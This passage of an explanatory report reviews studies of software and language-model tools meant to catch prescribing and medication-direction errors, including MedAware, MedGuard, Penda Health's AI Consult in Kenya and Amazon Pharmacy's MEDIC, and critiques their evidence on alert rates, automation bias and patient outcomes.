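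Real systems also compare the patient's age, test results, other drugs and dose. Such a model would almost certainly have flagged Garcia's 38½ tablets in San Francisco, but UCSF's ordinary rules flagged them too. The model would have helped only if Lucca had received so few false alerts that she read the alert about Garcia's dose.

### MedAware in Israel and Boston

Segal, Segev and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing drug prescription errors and adverse drug events*, tested the MedAware system for 16 months on one ward of Sheba Medical Center in Israel. It produced alerts for 0.4% of drug orders. The ward's staff judged 85% of the alerts clinically valid and 80% useful, and 43% led to a change in later orders, or about 17 alerts for every 10,000 orders.

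These figures are much better than those for most drug alerts, but few of the alerts concerned wrong clicks like the one that prompted Stein to start the company. Sixty per cent of the alerts appeared after the pharmacy had dispensed the drug, because the patient's condition had since changed. At most 16 alerts per 10,000 orders could therefore have stopped a wrong drug before it left the pharmacy.

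The later alerts may still be valuable, since over a third of preventable harm from medicines arises during monitoring and reporting. But doctors often adjust a patient's drugs when her blood pressure or pulse changes. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the changes the doctors would have made without an alert.

The people who assessed the alerts also had some stake in the system. Segal, who runs a medical department at Sheba, said in BioSpace's *Sheba Medical Bolsters Patient Safety Practices With MedAware®'s Medication Safety Platform* that the hospital had worked with MedAware to "hone its accuracy".

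In *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors*, Rozenblum, Rodriguez-Monguio and colleagues (2020) ran MedAware on old outpatient records from Boston, dated 2009 to 2013, so no doctor saw its alerts. The records covered 373,992 patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Brigham and Women's, Mass General test AI-driven patient safety platform*. The system generated 10,668 alerts, and the hospitals' existing software would not have produced 68.2% of them.

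The researchers checked a random sample of 300 alerts against the patients' charts and found that 92% were accurate according to the coded data, but only 79.7% were clinically valid. Some of the difference presumably comes from patients whose notes explained an order that looked wrong in the codes. If the new alerts were as valid as the rest, about 5,800 of them were sound warnings that the old software would have missed. The 68.2% doesn't measure how many of the old software's correct warnings MedAware would have missed.

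An earlier review in Boston had less favourable results. *Better medicine through machine learning* cites Gordon Schiff and colleagues, who found that three-quarters of MedAware's alerts were valid and three-quarters of the valid ones were useful, or about 56% of all alerts.

Rozenblum and colleagues also estimated that each alert could save more than $60 in the cost of treating harm. They cautioned, in comments quoted by TechTarget, that the value of such alerts depends on how clinicians respond and whether the alerts prevent harm. They also warned, in a release from the Joint Commission's journal, that other patient populations may need their own models. Outlier models flag unusual prescriptions, and a prescription that is unusual in a Boston clinic may be routine elsewhere.

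### MedGuard and the missing diagnosis

MedGuard, a system from the Taiwanese company AESOP Technology, looks for drugs that nothing in the patient's record explains. Its developers searched 1.3 billion Taiwanese prescriptions for drugs and diagnoses that commonly occur together, and for drugs that doctors commonly prescribe together. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks a table of these pairs for a match with the patient's diagnoses or other drugs. If it finds none, it warns the doctor and suggests diagnoses that would justify the order.

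Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, followed 44 doctors in a Taiwanese hospital's outpatient clinics throughout 2023. The doctors wrote 438,558 prescriptions (the paper's discussion gives 438,596), and MedGuard flagged 10,006 of them, or 2.28%. Doctors accepted at least one suggestion for 56.55% of the flagged prescriptions. At least one of the paper's authors is affiliated with AESOP.

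By comparison, doctors accept only about a fifth of ordinary drug interaction alerts. But accepting a MedGuard alert usually means adding a missing diagnosis to the record and leaving the prescription unchanged. Suppose a man has taken amlodipine for his blood pressure for years, and his doctor renews it without entering a diagnosis. MedGuard flags the drug and suggests "hypertension". The doctor clicks on the suggestion, and the patient goes home with the same tablets. In the study, doctors accepted 92 of the 146 suggestions for amlodipine, and all 92 added hypertension to the record.

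Liu and colleagues count added diagnoses and changed prescriptions together. An earlier two-year study of MedGuard, which they cite, separated the two. Doctors accepted 48.88% of the alerts, but only 28.08% of the accepted alerts led to a changed prescription:

0.4888 × 0.2808 ≈ 0.137

About 86% of the alerts therefore led to no change in the prescription, close to the override rate for ordinary interaction alerts. That version of MedGuard didn't suggest diagnoses, so the newer one may do better or worse.

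A missing diagnosis is still worth adding because other checks rely on it. For example, software can't warn that a new drug is dangerous in kidney disease if nobody has recorded the kidney disease. But a hospital that buys MedGuard to stop wrong drugs should count changed prescriptions and treat the added diagnoses as a separate benefit.

Suggesting a diagnosis can also cause a new kind of error. A hurried doctor who clicked on azathioprine by mistake may accept whichever disease would justify it. The alert then disappears, and the patient has a false diagnosis as well as the wrong drug. MedGuard made eight suggestions for methotrexate, and doctors accepted seven, each time by adding eczema. Those patients may all have had eczema, but the acceptance rate doesn't show whether they did.

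In many of the rejected alerts, the doctor had a sound reason for the prescription that was missing from MedGuard's table. Rheumatologists often prescribe omeprazole to protect the stomach from steroids, but MedGuard suggested that the patient had reflux or an ulcer. Psychiatrists use low doses of quetiapine for sleep or anxiety, but MedGuard mostly linked the drug with the illnesses that need high doses. Doctors accepted 97% of alerts in ophthalmology, 25% in psychiatry and none in rheumatology.

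Acceptance also fell during the year, from 72% to 51%. Liu and colleagues suggest that doctors had learned to avoid the obvious omissions, which left only the harder cases. Alert fatigue could also explain the decline, as could a change in users, since only 17 doctors used the system at first and whole departments joined later. Tracking the original 17 separately would have ruled out the last explanation, but distinguishing learning from fatigue would require someone to judge whether the rejected alerts were correct.

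### Learning from pharmacists' corrections

A model can avoid some of the outlier method's weaknesses if it learns from known errors instead of common practice. For example, if many doctors in a hospital prescribe too little of an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, an outlier model may score the low dose as normal. Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, cite a finding that about 20% of prescriptions for the newer anticoagulants contain at least one error. They also cite evidence that doses below the approved level raise the risk of stroke without reducing major bleeding.

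Jeong and colleagues built their system from 75,200 anticoagulant prescriptions at a South Korean hospital where pharmacists review every drug order. The pharmacists had recorded problems with 812 of the prescriptions, and the model learned to predict which new prescriptions would need their intervention. The researchers combined the model with more than 1,100 fixed rules. The system flags any order that breaks a rule, and the model scores the rest.

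The researchers then tested the system at three hospitals. Pharmacists reviewed every anticoagulant prescription written on the test days, including those without an alert, which let the researchers count missed errors as well as false alarms.

| Test | Prescriptions | Flagged | Needed intervention | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, two days | 466 | 88 (18.9%) | 12 | 13.6% |
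| Hospital B, five days | 966 | 310 (32.1%) | 82 | 26.5% |
| Hospital C, five days | 417 | 117 (28.1%) | 22 | 18.8% |
| Hospital C, prospective, one day | 31 | 7 (22.6%) | 4 | 57.1% |

The system flagged all 120 prescriptions that needed intervention. The prospective test included only four of these, so its confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 40% to 100%. The larger tests give better evidence, although they were retrospective and lasted only a few days.

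This high sensitivity came with many alerts, most of which needed no intervention. Jeong and colleagues send the alerts to pharmacists, who already review the orders and can discard false alarms before anyone phones a doctor. They cite another system in which this kind of filtering raised the positive predictive value from 20.1% to 71%. This spares doctors the interruptions, but a hospital needs enough pharmacists to review the alerts.

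A model trained on pharmacists' corrections can't learn about errors the pharmacists overlooked. It may also fit one hospital's standards too closely. The model produced 39% of the alerts at hospital B, compared with 26% at the hospital where it was trained. The researchers think missing laboratory results probably caused the difference.

### Language models as reviewers

In the NHS evaluation, Normand and colleagues used an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The model flagged every patient with a problem, but only 46.9% of its reviews were entirely correct.

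That share is even lower among patients who had a problem. Of the 130 fully correct reviews, 59 were for patients who had none. The model identified every issue and proposed the right remedy for 71 of the 206 patients with a problem, or about a third.

The researchers found 178 failures, and only 25 were factual, such as wrongly implying that a heart drug contained an opioid. The other 153 (86%) involved the patient's circumstances or the way doctors and pharmacies work. One woman was taking a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet of ramipril, a blood pressure drug. The model flagged this as duplication and recommended stopping the smaller tablet, but she needed both because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg.

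In another case, a frail 80-year-old woman with heart and kidney disease had stopped four heart medicines nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting them all. Each recommendation followed a standard guideline, but together they did not reflect the likely aim of her care, which was comfort rather than a longer life.

A clinician judged that 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or mild harm if someone had followed the advice without checking it. One could have caused severe harm because the model advised stopping verapamil at once and did not account for the patient's need for it to control her heart rate.

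A newer model would probably make fewer factual errors. It might still misjudge patients like these, because the records contained only coded entries and left out the notes where doctors might have explained their reasons. The researchers also chose patients so that about three-quarters had a problem. Fewer patients have one in ordinary practice, so a larger share of the model's flags would be false.

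The model was also inconsistent. When the researchers ran it again on patients it had passed, it flagged 37% of them. They calculated from its consistency across runs that it should have agreed with the clinician on at most 87.8% of patients, but it agreed on 95.7%. They attribute the gap to the clinician having seen the model's answers first. A pharmacist who reads an LLM's review before forming her own opinion may be influenced in the same way.

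In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of collaboration with six pharmacists in Singapore. The researchers wrote 40 fictional cases from 16 specialties, containing 91 errors adapted from real reports. Each pharmacist reviewed one set of cases alone and another with written advice from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from Anthropic.

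The pharmacists identified 46% of the errors without the LLM and 61% with it. Of the errors that could cause serious harm, the LLM identified 52% by itself and the pharmacists identified 66% with its help. But overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the pharmacists, the LLM and the two together (p = 0.38). With so few pharmacists, chance could explain the improvement.

Wrong doses and frequencies were the exception, as pharmacists caught 52% of them on their own but only 43% with the LLM. This difference may also be chance, but automation bias would produce the same pattern. If the LLM's advice lists two interactions but doesn't mention a wrong dose, a busy pharmacist may deal with the interactions and assume the dose is fine.

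### Fewer alerts and missed errors

*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (Bonesteel, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that MedAware generated nearly 100 times fewer alerts at Sheba than the hospital's older rules and caused more than eight times as many prescribing changes. Two of its authors, Eyal Zimlichman and David Bates, also worked on the Sheba and Boston studies.

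The second figure probably refers to changes per alert. According to Siwicki, in *Sheba Medical Center validates machine learning-based meds decision support tech*, Segal said that doctors ignore nearly 95% of rule-based alerts. MedAware's 43% is between eight and nine times the remaining 5%. If that 5% applied to Sheba's older rules, then 10,000 orders would have produced roughly:

- Older rules: 4,000 alerts × 5% = 200 changes
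- MedAware: 40 alerts × 43% = 17 changes

On these assumptions, the rules led doctors to change about 12 times as many orders as MedAware did, but also interrupted them 3,800 times without changing an order. Many of the 200 changes may have been trivial, though a hospital that replaced its rules with the model would lose some of them. Segal's ward ran MedAware on top of the older system, so its doctors received slightly more alerts than before. A model can relieve alert fatigue only if the hospital also switches off some of its rules.

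There is also little evidence on whether fewer alerts make patients safer. Segal and colleagues counted changed orders, and Rozenblum and colleagues estimated costs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure harm to patients, as do Jeong and colleagues.

Missed errors may matter more as alerts become rarer. A doctor who sees one alert a day, and finds it usually right, may start to take the absence of an alert as approval, whereas a doctor who dismisses 50 useless alerts a day has no reason to trust the software when it shows nothing. Bonesteel and colleagues warn against relying too much on such technology and note that its accuracy depends on complete data.

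MedGuard passed 428,552 prescriptions during the 2023 study. If 0.5% of those contained an error, it missed about 2,100. That percentage is hypothetical, but a hospital could estimate the real one by having pharmacists review a random sample of prescriptions that the model didn't flag. At 0.5%, a sample of 1,000 would contain about five errors, enough to reveal a serious problem but too few to measure the error rate precisely.

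The screen could also show what the model could not check, with a line such as "Dose not checked: no recent kidney test", so that doctors don't take the absence of an alert to mean that the dose is safe. The line should appear only when the missing information could change the prescription, or doctors will soon stop reading it too.

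## A language model that warns clinicians during the visit

The NHS and Singapore studies tested LLMs on stored records and fictional cases. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, uses an LLM to check the notes while the patient is still in the clinic. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a supervised internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor.

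Penda calls the tool AI Consult. Its first version gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, found that officers used this version in 46.8% of consultations between July and September 2024. In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that runs automatically. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced.

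### What triggers a warning

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version, which sends the notes to the model whenever the officer finishes typing in one of five fields and moves on. The fields hold the patient's main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. The model also receives a summary of clinical guidelines and details of how Penda's clinics work. It returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average.

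| Colour | Meaning | What the officer sees | Must she respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | No |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell she can click to read the advice | No |
| Red | A danger to the patient | A pop-up | Yes, she must acknowledge it to continue |

A red alert interrupts the officer but is not a hard stop, because the officer can acknowledge it and leave the prescription unchanged. Penda reserved red alerts for probable or severe problems. During the 2025 study, the model returned 155,450 responses over 20,589 visits, about 7.5 per visit, which is too many to show each one as a pop-up.

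In one case in OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), a blood test showed anaemia, but the officer had recorded only tonsillitis. AI Consult flagged the anaemia, and the officer added it to the diagnosis.

A yellow response can also point to a serious problem, even though clinicians can carry on without reading it. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but she received a yellow message recommending that she check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

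### Setting the thresholds and the timing

Penda set AI Consult's thresholds in words, describing what each colour meant and giving the model examples of each. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or heart rate, had to produce a red alert because an officer can't safely choose tests or make a diagnosis without them.

In early tests, the model also returned red for gaps in the patient's history. The missing questions were reasonable, but answering them all would have required much longer notes than Penda's officers usually write, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Its clinics don't routinely measure children's blood pressure, so it also had to stop alerts about those missing readings.

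Although written thresholds are easy to change, their effects are hard to predict. Even after these adjustments, one officer complained that the tool kept changing its approach to treatment, and another said it flagged a single immediate dose as incomplete treatment.

The first design had only red pop-ups. Penda then added yellow ones for less urgent advice. It also added the green tick, because officers who saw nothing would wait in case an alert was still coming.

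Penda also considered running the check only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan. An officer who has just told a mother that her son needs an antibiotic will find it awkward to call them back and say that he doesn't. Checking each field as the officer leaves it gives the officer advice earlier, but only if the officer types during the visit. Some officers wrote their notes afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicines, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

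The triggers caused another problem in testing. An officer might be halfway through her clinical notes when a red alert appeared about an earlier field. When she clicked to acknowledge it, the software treated the notes as finished and sent the half-written text to the model, which could return another red alert. Acknowledging the new alert restarted the cycle. Engineers fixed this by excluding acknowledgements from the triggers.

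### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. The model also ran during the other officers' visits, but the software hid its responses and stored them for comparison.

Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups add up to 39,579. The gap probably comes from two transposed digits, since OpenAI's web page lists 20,859 visits with the tool and the paper lists 20,589.

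A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The table covers visits from March onwards, after officers had a month to get used to the tool. The first two columns are calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Visits per error avoided |
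|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | about 28% | about 19% | 31.8% (21.9–40.5) | 11.3 |
| Tests | about 35% | about 31% | 10.3% (1.0–18.8) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% | 16.0% (6.9–24.2) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | about 57% | about 49% | 12.7% (6.8–18.3) | 13.9 |

By these ratings, officers with the tool still made a treatment error in about half of their visits. These errors included missing advice or follow-up plans as well as wrong drugs. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly more often than expected by chance, but random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

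A more serious weakness is that the physicians judged care from the notes, without seeing the patients. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters by the end compared with 490 without it. A fuller note can make the same care look better, which may be why history-taking improved most. Note length is somewhat less likely to have distorted the treatment result, because the record lists the medicines however brief the notes are. The physicians found fewer wrong medicines in the group with the tool.

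OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians, so it had a stake in the result and some influence over how the researchers measured it.

The tool also seemed to lengthen visits. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without. At 3.4 extra minutes per visit, officers spent about 47 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided, though the tool also prevented other kinds of error. In a later trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool may add much less time than these figures suggest.

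The colours partly matched the physicians' judgement. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the model's last response about treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. Automation bias could make a green tick on a flawed treatment more dangerous than the absence of an alert in an ordinary system, because the officer would take the tick as a sign that her work had been checked.

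### Unresolved red alerts and coaching

Penda tracked the share of visits in which the model's last response in at least one category was red. At the start, this was 35–40% in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts. OpenAI says officers often ignored red alerts at first because they did not realise how important the alerts were. Some alerts also arrived late or did not appear reliably.

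In March, Penda began coaching the officers. Experienced colleagues explained how the tool had helped in real cases, and each officer learned her rate of unresolved alerts and how it ranked against her peers' rates. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others.

Treatment errors followed a similar pattern. The tool reduced them by 4.3% in the first month and by 12.7% once coaching had begun. The confidence interval for the first month ran from 3% more errors to 11% fewer. Coaching probably helped, but Penda had also sped up the software and improved the model's instructions during the first month, and the officers had gained experience. No group used the improved tool without coaching, so the study can't separate these causes.

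Coaching did not work for everyone. The rate of unresolved alerts fell from 20% to zero for officers at the best tenth percentile, but it rose again towards the end for those at the worst.

Ranking officers by unresolved alerts also gives them a reason to write whatever clears an alert. If an alert flags a missing follow-up plan, an officer can clear it by typing "return in three days", whether or not she tells the patient. When Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models rate the notes, the models found 19% and 22% fewer treatment errors, while physicians found 13% fewer. The researchers acknowledge that officers may have learned to write notes that suit an LLM, which could explain the gap.

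The officers also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the model's first response in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% with the tool, but stayed at 45–50% without it. This is better evidence of learning than the Indian experiment on interaction warnings provided, because Penda's software recorded the model's responses to early drafts as well as final ones. The share also fell when only first responses about treatment were counted. But the officers may have learned to write better notes, to prescribe better, or both. Penda also didn't switch the tool off to see whether the improvement lasted.

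Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, including one about a death in each group. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing an officer without the tool. The model's responses, which were hidden from the officer, included several red alerts advising closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the other group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the model returned several red alerts advising oxygen and another check of breathing. Nobody knows whether the officer saw them, because the visit was early in the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably and the software did not record acknowledgements.

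Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable, but the reviewers knew how the cases had ended. Nearly half of all visits began with a red alert, so finding one in a fatal case proves little by itself. The content of these alerts is stronger evidence, because they described the right danger.

The tool also missed errors. In one report, an officer prescribed a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy, and AI Consult did not suggest a safer one.

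### A trial that counted treatment failures

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a randomised trial that began four days after the first study ended and ran until 16 July 2025. The researchers assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. The callers did not know which patients had seen an officer with the tool.

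The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Kenyan family physicians, who also didn't know the group assignments, decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, 2.0%), but after adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a benefit.

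If the tool had no effect, about 98 of the 196 failures would be expected in its group, and the raw count was only four higher. An uneven mix of clinics could easily have produced that gap. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients with the tool but 9% of those without it, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of those with it and 13% of those without.

In an invented example with two clinics, the tool reduces failures by a fifth in each, but it could still appear to increase failures overall because most of the patients with the tool attend clinic A, where failures are more common.

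| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) |

Something similar probably happened in Kenya, although the paper doesn't list the failures at each clinic. Differences between individual officers could have had the same effect.

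The adjusted result is the fairer comparison, but it depends on a statistical model fitted to little data, with fewer than two failures per officer. The researchers also report that the estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. This is limited evidence of a consistent benefit, because their model pulls the estimate for each small clinic towards the overall average.

The researchers estimated five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. NPR reported the adjusted result as a 23% decrease, which could give the impression that fewer patients in the group with the tool had a treatment failure.

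The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. On the same assumptions, detecting a 23% reduction would take at least 40,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference. The result makes it unlikely that the tool halves failures, but the trial was too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none. Deaths and hospital admissions were even rarer than failures, affecting 14 patients with the tool and 17 without, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool.

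### Good advice, partly followed

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

That is a much better response than most drug alerts get, but the physicians considered the officers' decisions about the advice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Officers rejected the advice outright in 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified decisions involved following some or all of it. In most of these, the officer probably acted on part of the advice and left out something important.

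An alert can be safe and appropriate without being useful. Advice to repeat a temperature reading, for example, may be sensible but change nothing. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, and that the rest are seldom wrong.

Officers also need to recognise bad advice. In their study of the earlier, on-request version, Agweyu and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 consultations. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), most often recommending an unsuitable medicine, and officers followed at least part of that advice in 67 of them. Follow-up found no patient harmed. But in 118 consultations, the model's advice helped remove a risk that was in the officer's original notes.

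Penda's own audit of 100 responses from that version had found none harmful. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 would be less than one in a thousand. Either the two sets of reviewers judged harm differently or the samples were not comparable. An organisation that plans to rely on such an audit should have outsiders repeat it.

### Why patients may not have benefited

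The trial found no significant difference in the prescribing that researchers examined most closely. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics with AI Consult and 79% without it. Six of 30 antimalarial prescriptions with the tool lacked a positive malaria test, compared with seven of 29 without it. These groups were small, and the odds of correct antibiotic use could have been anywhere from about half as high to 55% higher with the tool, so the trial doesn't show that AI Consult leaves prescribing unchanged.

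Across all patients, spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the main results, and they suggest that officers may have chosen cheaper antibiotics instead of prescribing fewer. The $0.04 excludes the cost of building the software and coaching staff.

The trial could have missed a modest benefit because failures were rare and follow-up lasted only 14 days, whereas untreated high blood pressure takes years to cause a stroke. But a longer trial would help only if officers with the tool had treated conditions like high blood pressure better, and there is no sign that they did. Officers with the tool started treatment for 23 of 132 patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, compared with 36 of 153 for officers without it, a difference that may be due to chance.

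Partial adherence is a more convincing explanation. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice. But in the study earlier that year, the clearest improvement came after Penda began coaching and ranking officers.

The tool may also have improved the notes more than the care. In 2,000 consultations, the physicians gave better ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the tool, with odds about 70% higher for each. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes this as an improvement in decisions. But the software let officers copy the model's suggestions into the record, so a better recorded plan may not mean that the patient received different treatment.

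The comparison group may also have learned from AI Consult before the trial. Officers had used the first version in nearly half of consultations in mid-2024, and half of Penda's officers had the second version until days before the trial began. Some officers in the comparison group had probably used one or both. If they remembered what they had learned from the alerts, the trial would underestimate the tool's benefit.

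A newer model might catch errors that GPT-4o marked green, but it wouldn't by itself make officers act on good advice. Penda could test whether alerts change care by comparing the medicines patients collect after a visible red alert about a prescription with those they collect after a hidden one. Its software can already record both kinds of alert.

### An emergency department where use declined

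*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a pilot of SHAKED, a tool built on several LLMs, in the emergency department of a specialist hospital. According to Nature Medicine's summary, the hospital introduced the tool safely, but clinicians' use of it declined steadily over four weeks.

An emergency department tool of the same name at Rambam hospital in Haifa, Israel, suggests diagnoses and treatments. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (July 2026) reported that the hospital had been using it for six months. Its developers said it had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. If this is the same system, the hospital evidently still found a use for it, but the developers' figures concern speed and don't show whether doctors made fewer errors.

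Clinicians' use of an LLM tool doesn't always fall over time. In nearly every Penda clinic, officers' use of the first version of AI Consult rose between July and September 2024. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* reports a one-month hospital pilot in which 18 of 28 senior doctors used an LLM every day and five tried it and stopped.

Doctors may use a tool less because they have tired of it, or because they have learned which patients it helps with and stopped consulting it about the rest. A hospital could tell which by checking whether use also falls for difficult cases, where a second opinion is most likely to change the treatment.

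Officers can't stop using the current AI Consult in the same way, because it runs automatically. Alert fatigue would instead appear as a growing share of red alerts that officers acknowledge but don't resolve. Each Kenyan study lasted about 12 weeks, which is too short to show whether officers would still respond to red alerts after a year.

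## Approving what an AI has drafted or checked

Penda's officers wrote their own notes before AI Consult commented on them. In other systems, the AI drafts an instruction or checks a drug first, and a person reviews its work. The main danger is that the reviewer approves it too readily.

### Drafting directions at Amazon Pharmacy

A doctor's prescription may read "1 tab po qd", shorthand for one tablet by mouth once a day. At Amazon Pharmacy, a technician turns this into directions the patient can follow, and a pharmacist checks them. If the pharmacist finds a mistake, such as "daily" for a weekly dose of methotrexate, she sends the directions back and the pharmacy counts it as a near miss.

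Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe MEDIC, which drafts the directions for the technician. The team included Amazon staff. MEDIC works in three stages:

1. Hundreds of rules based on pharmacists' knowledge expand abbreviations and correct typing errors.
2. A small language model labels the parts of the direction: the verb, the dose, the route, the frequency and any extras such as "for pain". It doesn't write any text.
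3. Ordinary software assembles the parts into a sentence and fills some gaps, such as a missing "take", from a catalogue of drugs.

MEDIC stops without suggesting anything in five situations:

- A part of the direction conflicts with the catalogue, such as "apply" for a tablet.
- The direction seems to contain two values for the same part, such as two different doses.
- There is a dose but no verb, for a drug that needs one.
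- There is no frequency.
- The drug is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose.

The technician can accept, edit or reject MEDIC's draft, but has to write the directions herself if it doesn't produce one. As she types, the software compares her directions with the prescription and flags any differences. The pharmacist still checks the result.

If the technician rejects or heavily edits a draft, or the pharmacist finds an error in one the technician accepted, the case goes to a queue where specialists look for the cause. They use what they find to correct the catalogue and retrain the model. A wrong draft that both the technician and the pharmacist approve never reaches that queue.

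### What the refusal rules contribute

Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with a larger model that was trained on 1.5 million past prescriptions and wrote the directions itself. Reviewers counted the errors in both systems' drafts for 1,200 prescriptions that would have caused a near miss if a technician had accepted the draft. The larger model's drafts contained 1.51 times as many of these errors as MEDIC's (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.31).

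But MEDIC produced a draft for only about 80% of the prescriptions, and on those the larger model made 42% fewer errors. The larger model did worse overall because it also produced confident drafts for the remaining prescriptions, whose text was often incomplete or contradictory. MEDIC's advantage therefore came from its rules for when not to produce a draft, and the larger model might have outperformed it with the same rules.

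The comparison also favours MEDIC because it counts the directions MEDIC leaves blank as error-free. Technicians who write those directions, for the difficult fifth of prescriptions, will make some mistakes, and the researchers did not add these to MEDIC's total.

Claude 2.1, a general-purpose LLM from 2023, made 4.38 times as many errors as MEDIC, even after seeing ten examples. In one case it added an extra dose of insulin at bedtime. Claude received only the prescriber's wording, while MEDIC could look up whether the drug was a tablet or an injection. In a small separate test, general-purpose models did better when the researchers supplied those details, and current models would probably do better still.

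### A third fewer near misses

Amazon then used MEDIC in place of its existing drafting software, which combined rules with an older machine learning model. Near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). The 3% reduction given in AHRQ PSNet's summary of the paper is probably a typing error, since Stanford (2025), where one of the researchers works, also reports about 33%.

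This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the pharmacy could have contributed. Amazon also kept the actual rates confidential, so readers cannot calculate how many errors MEDIC prevented per 1,000 prescriptions.

Mohsen Bayati, one of the researchers, told Stanford that near misses "can be used as a proxy for errors". As with the counts of cancelled orders, a fall in near misses is good news only if people still catch the same share of errors. Suppose 100 wrong directions used to reach the pharmacist each month and she caught 90. After the change she catches 60, a third fewer. The invented figures below show two ways this could happen.

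| | Wrong directions reaching the pharmacist | Share she catches | Near misses | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| After, if she checks as carefully | 67 | 90% | 60 | 7 |
| After, if she checks less carefully | 80 | 75% | 60 | 20 |

The near-miss count would be the same in both cases, but twice as many errors would reach patients in the second. Technicians also accepted a larger share of drafts from MEDIC than from the old software, and the share of accepted drafts that they edited fell by 44%. Either better drafts or too much trust in the software would explain both changes. A second pharmacist could settle the question by rechecking a random sample of approved directions.

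The evidence for MEDIC's flags has a similar gap. In a test on 795 errors that pharmacists had caught, the software flagged 95.1%. The test included no errors that pharmacists had missed. It also included no correct directions, so it couldn't measure how many false alarms a technician would see.

Even a perfect MEDIC would pass on many of the prescriber's errors, because its model is trained to extract what the prescriber wrote. If a doctor mistakenly orders methotrexate daily, the draft will probably read "daily" and match the prescription. *Using AI to improve medication safety* (Westbrook, Wabe and Raban, 2024) comments that reducing medication errors for patients "will require interventions that go further" than translating pharmacy language.

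### Checking pills with an AI's advice

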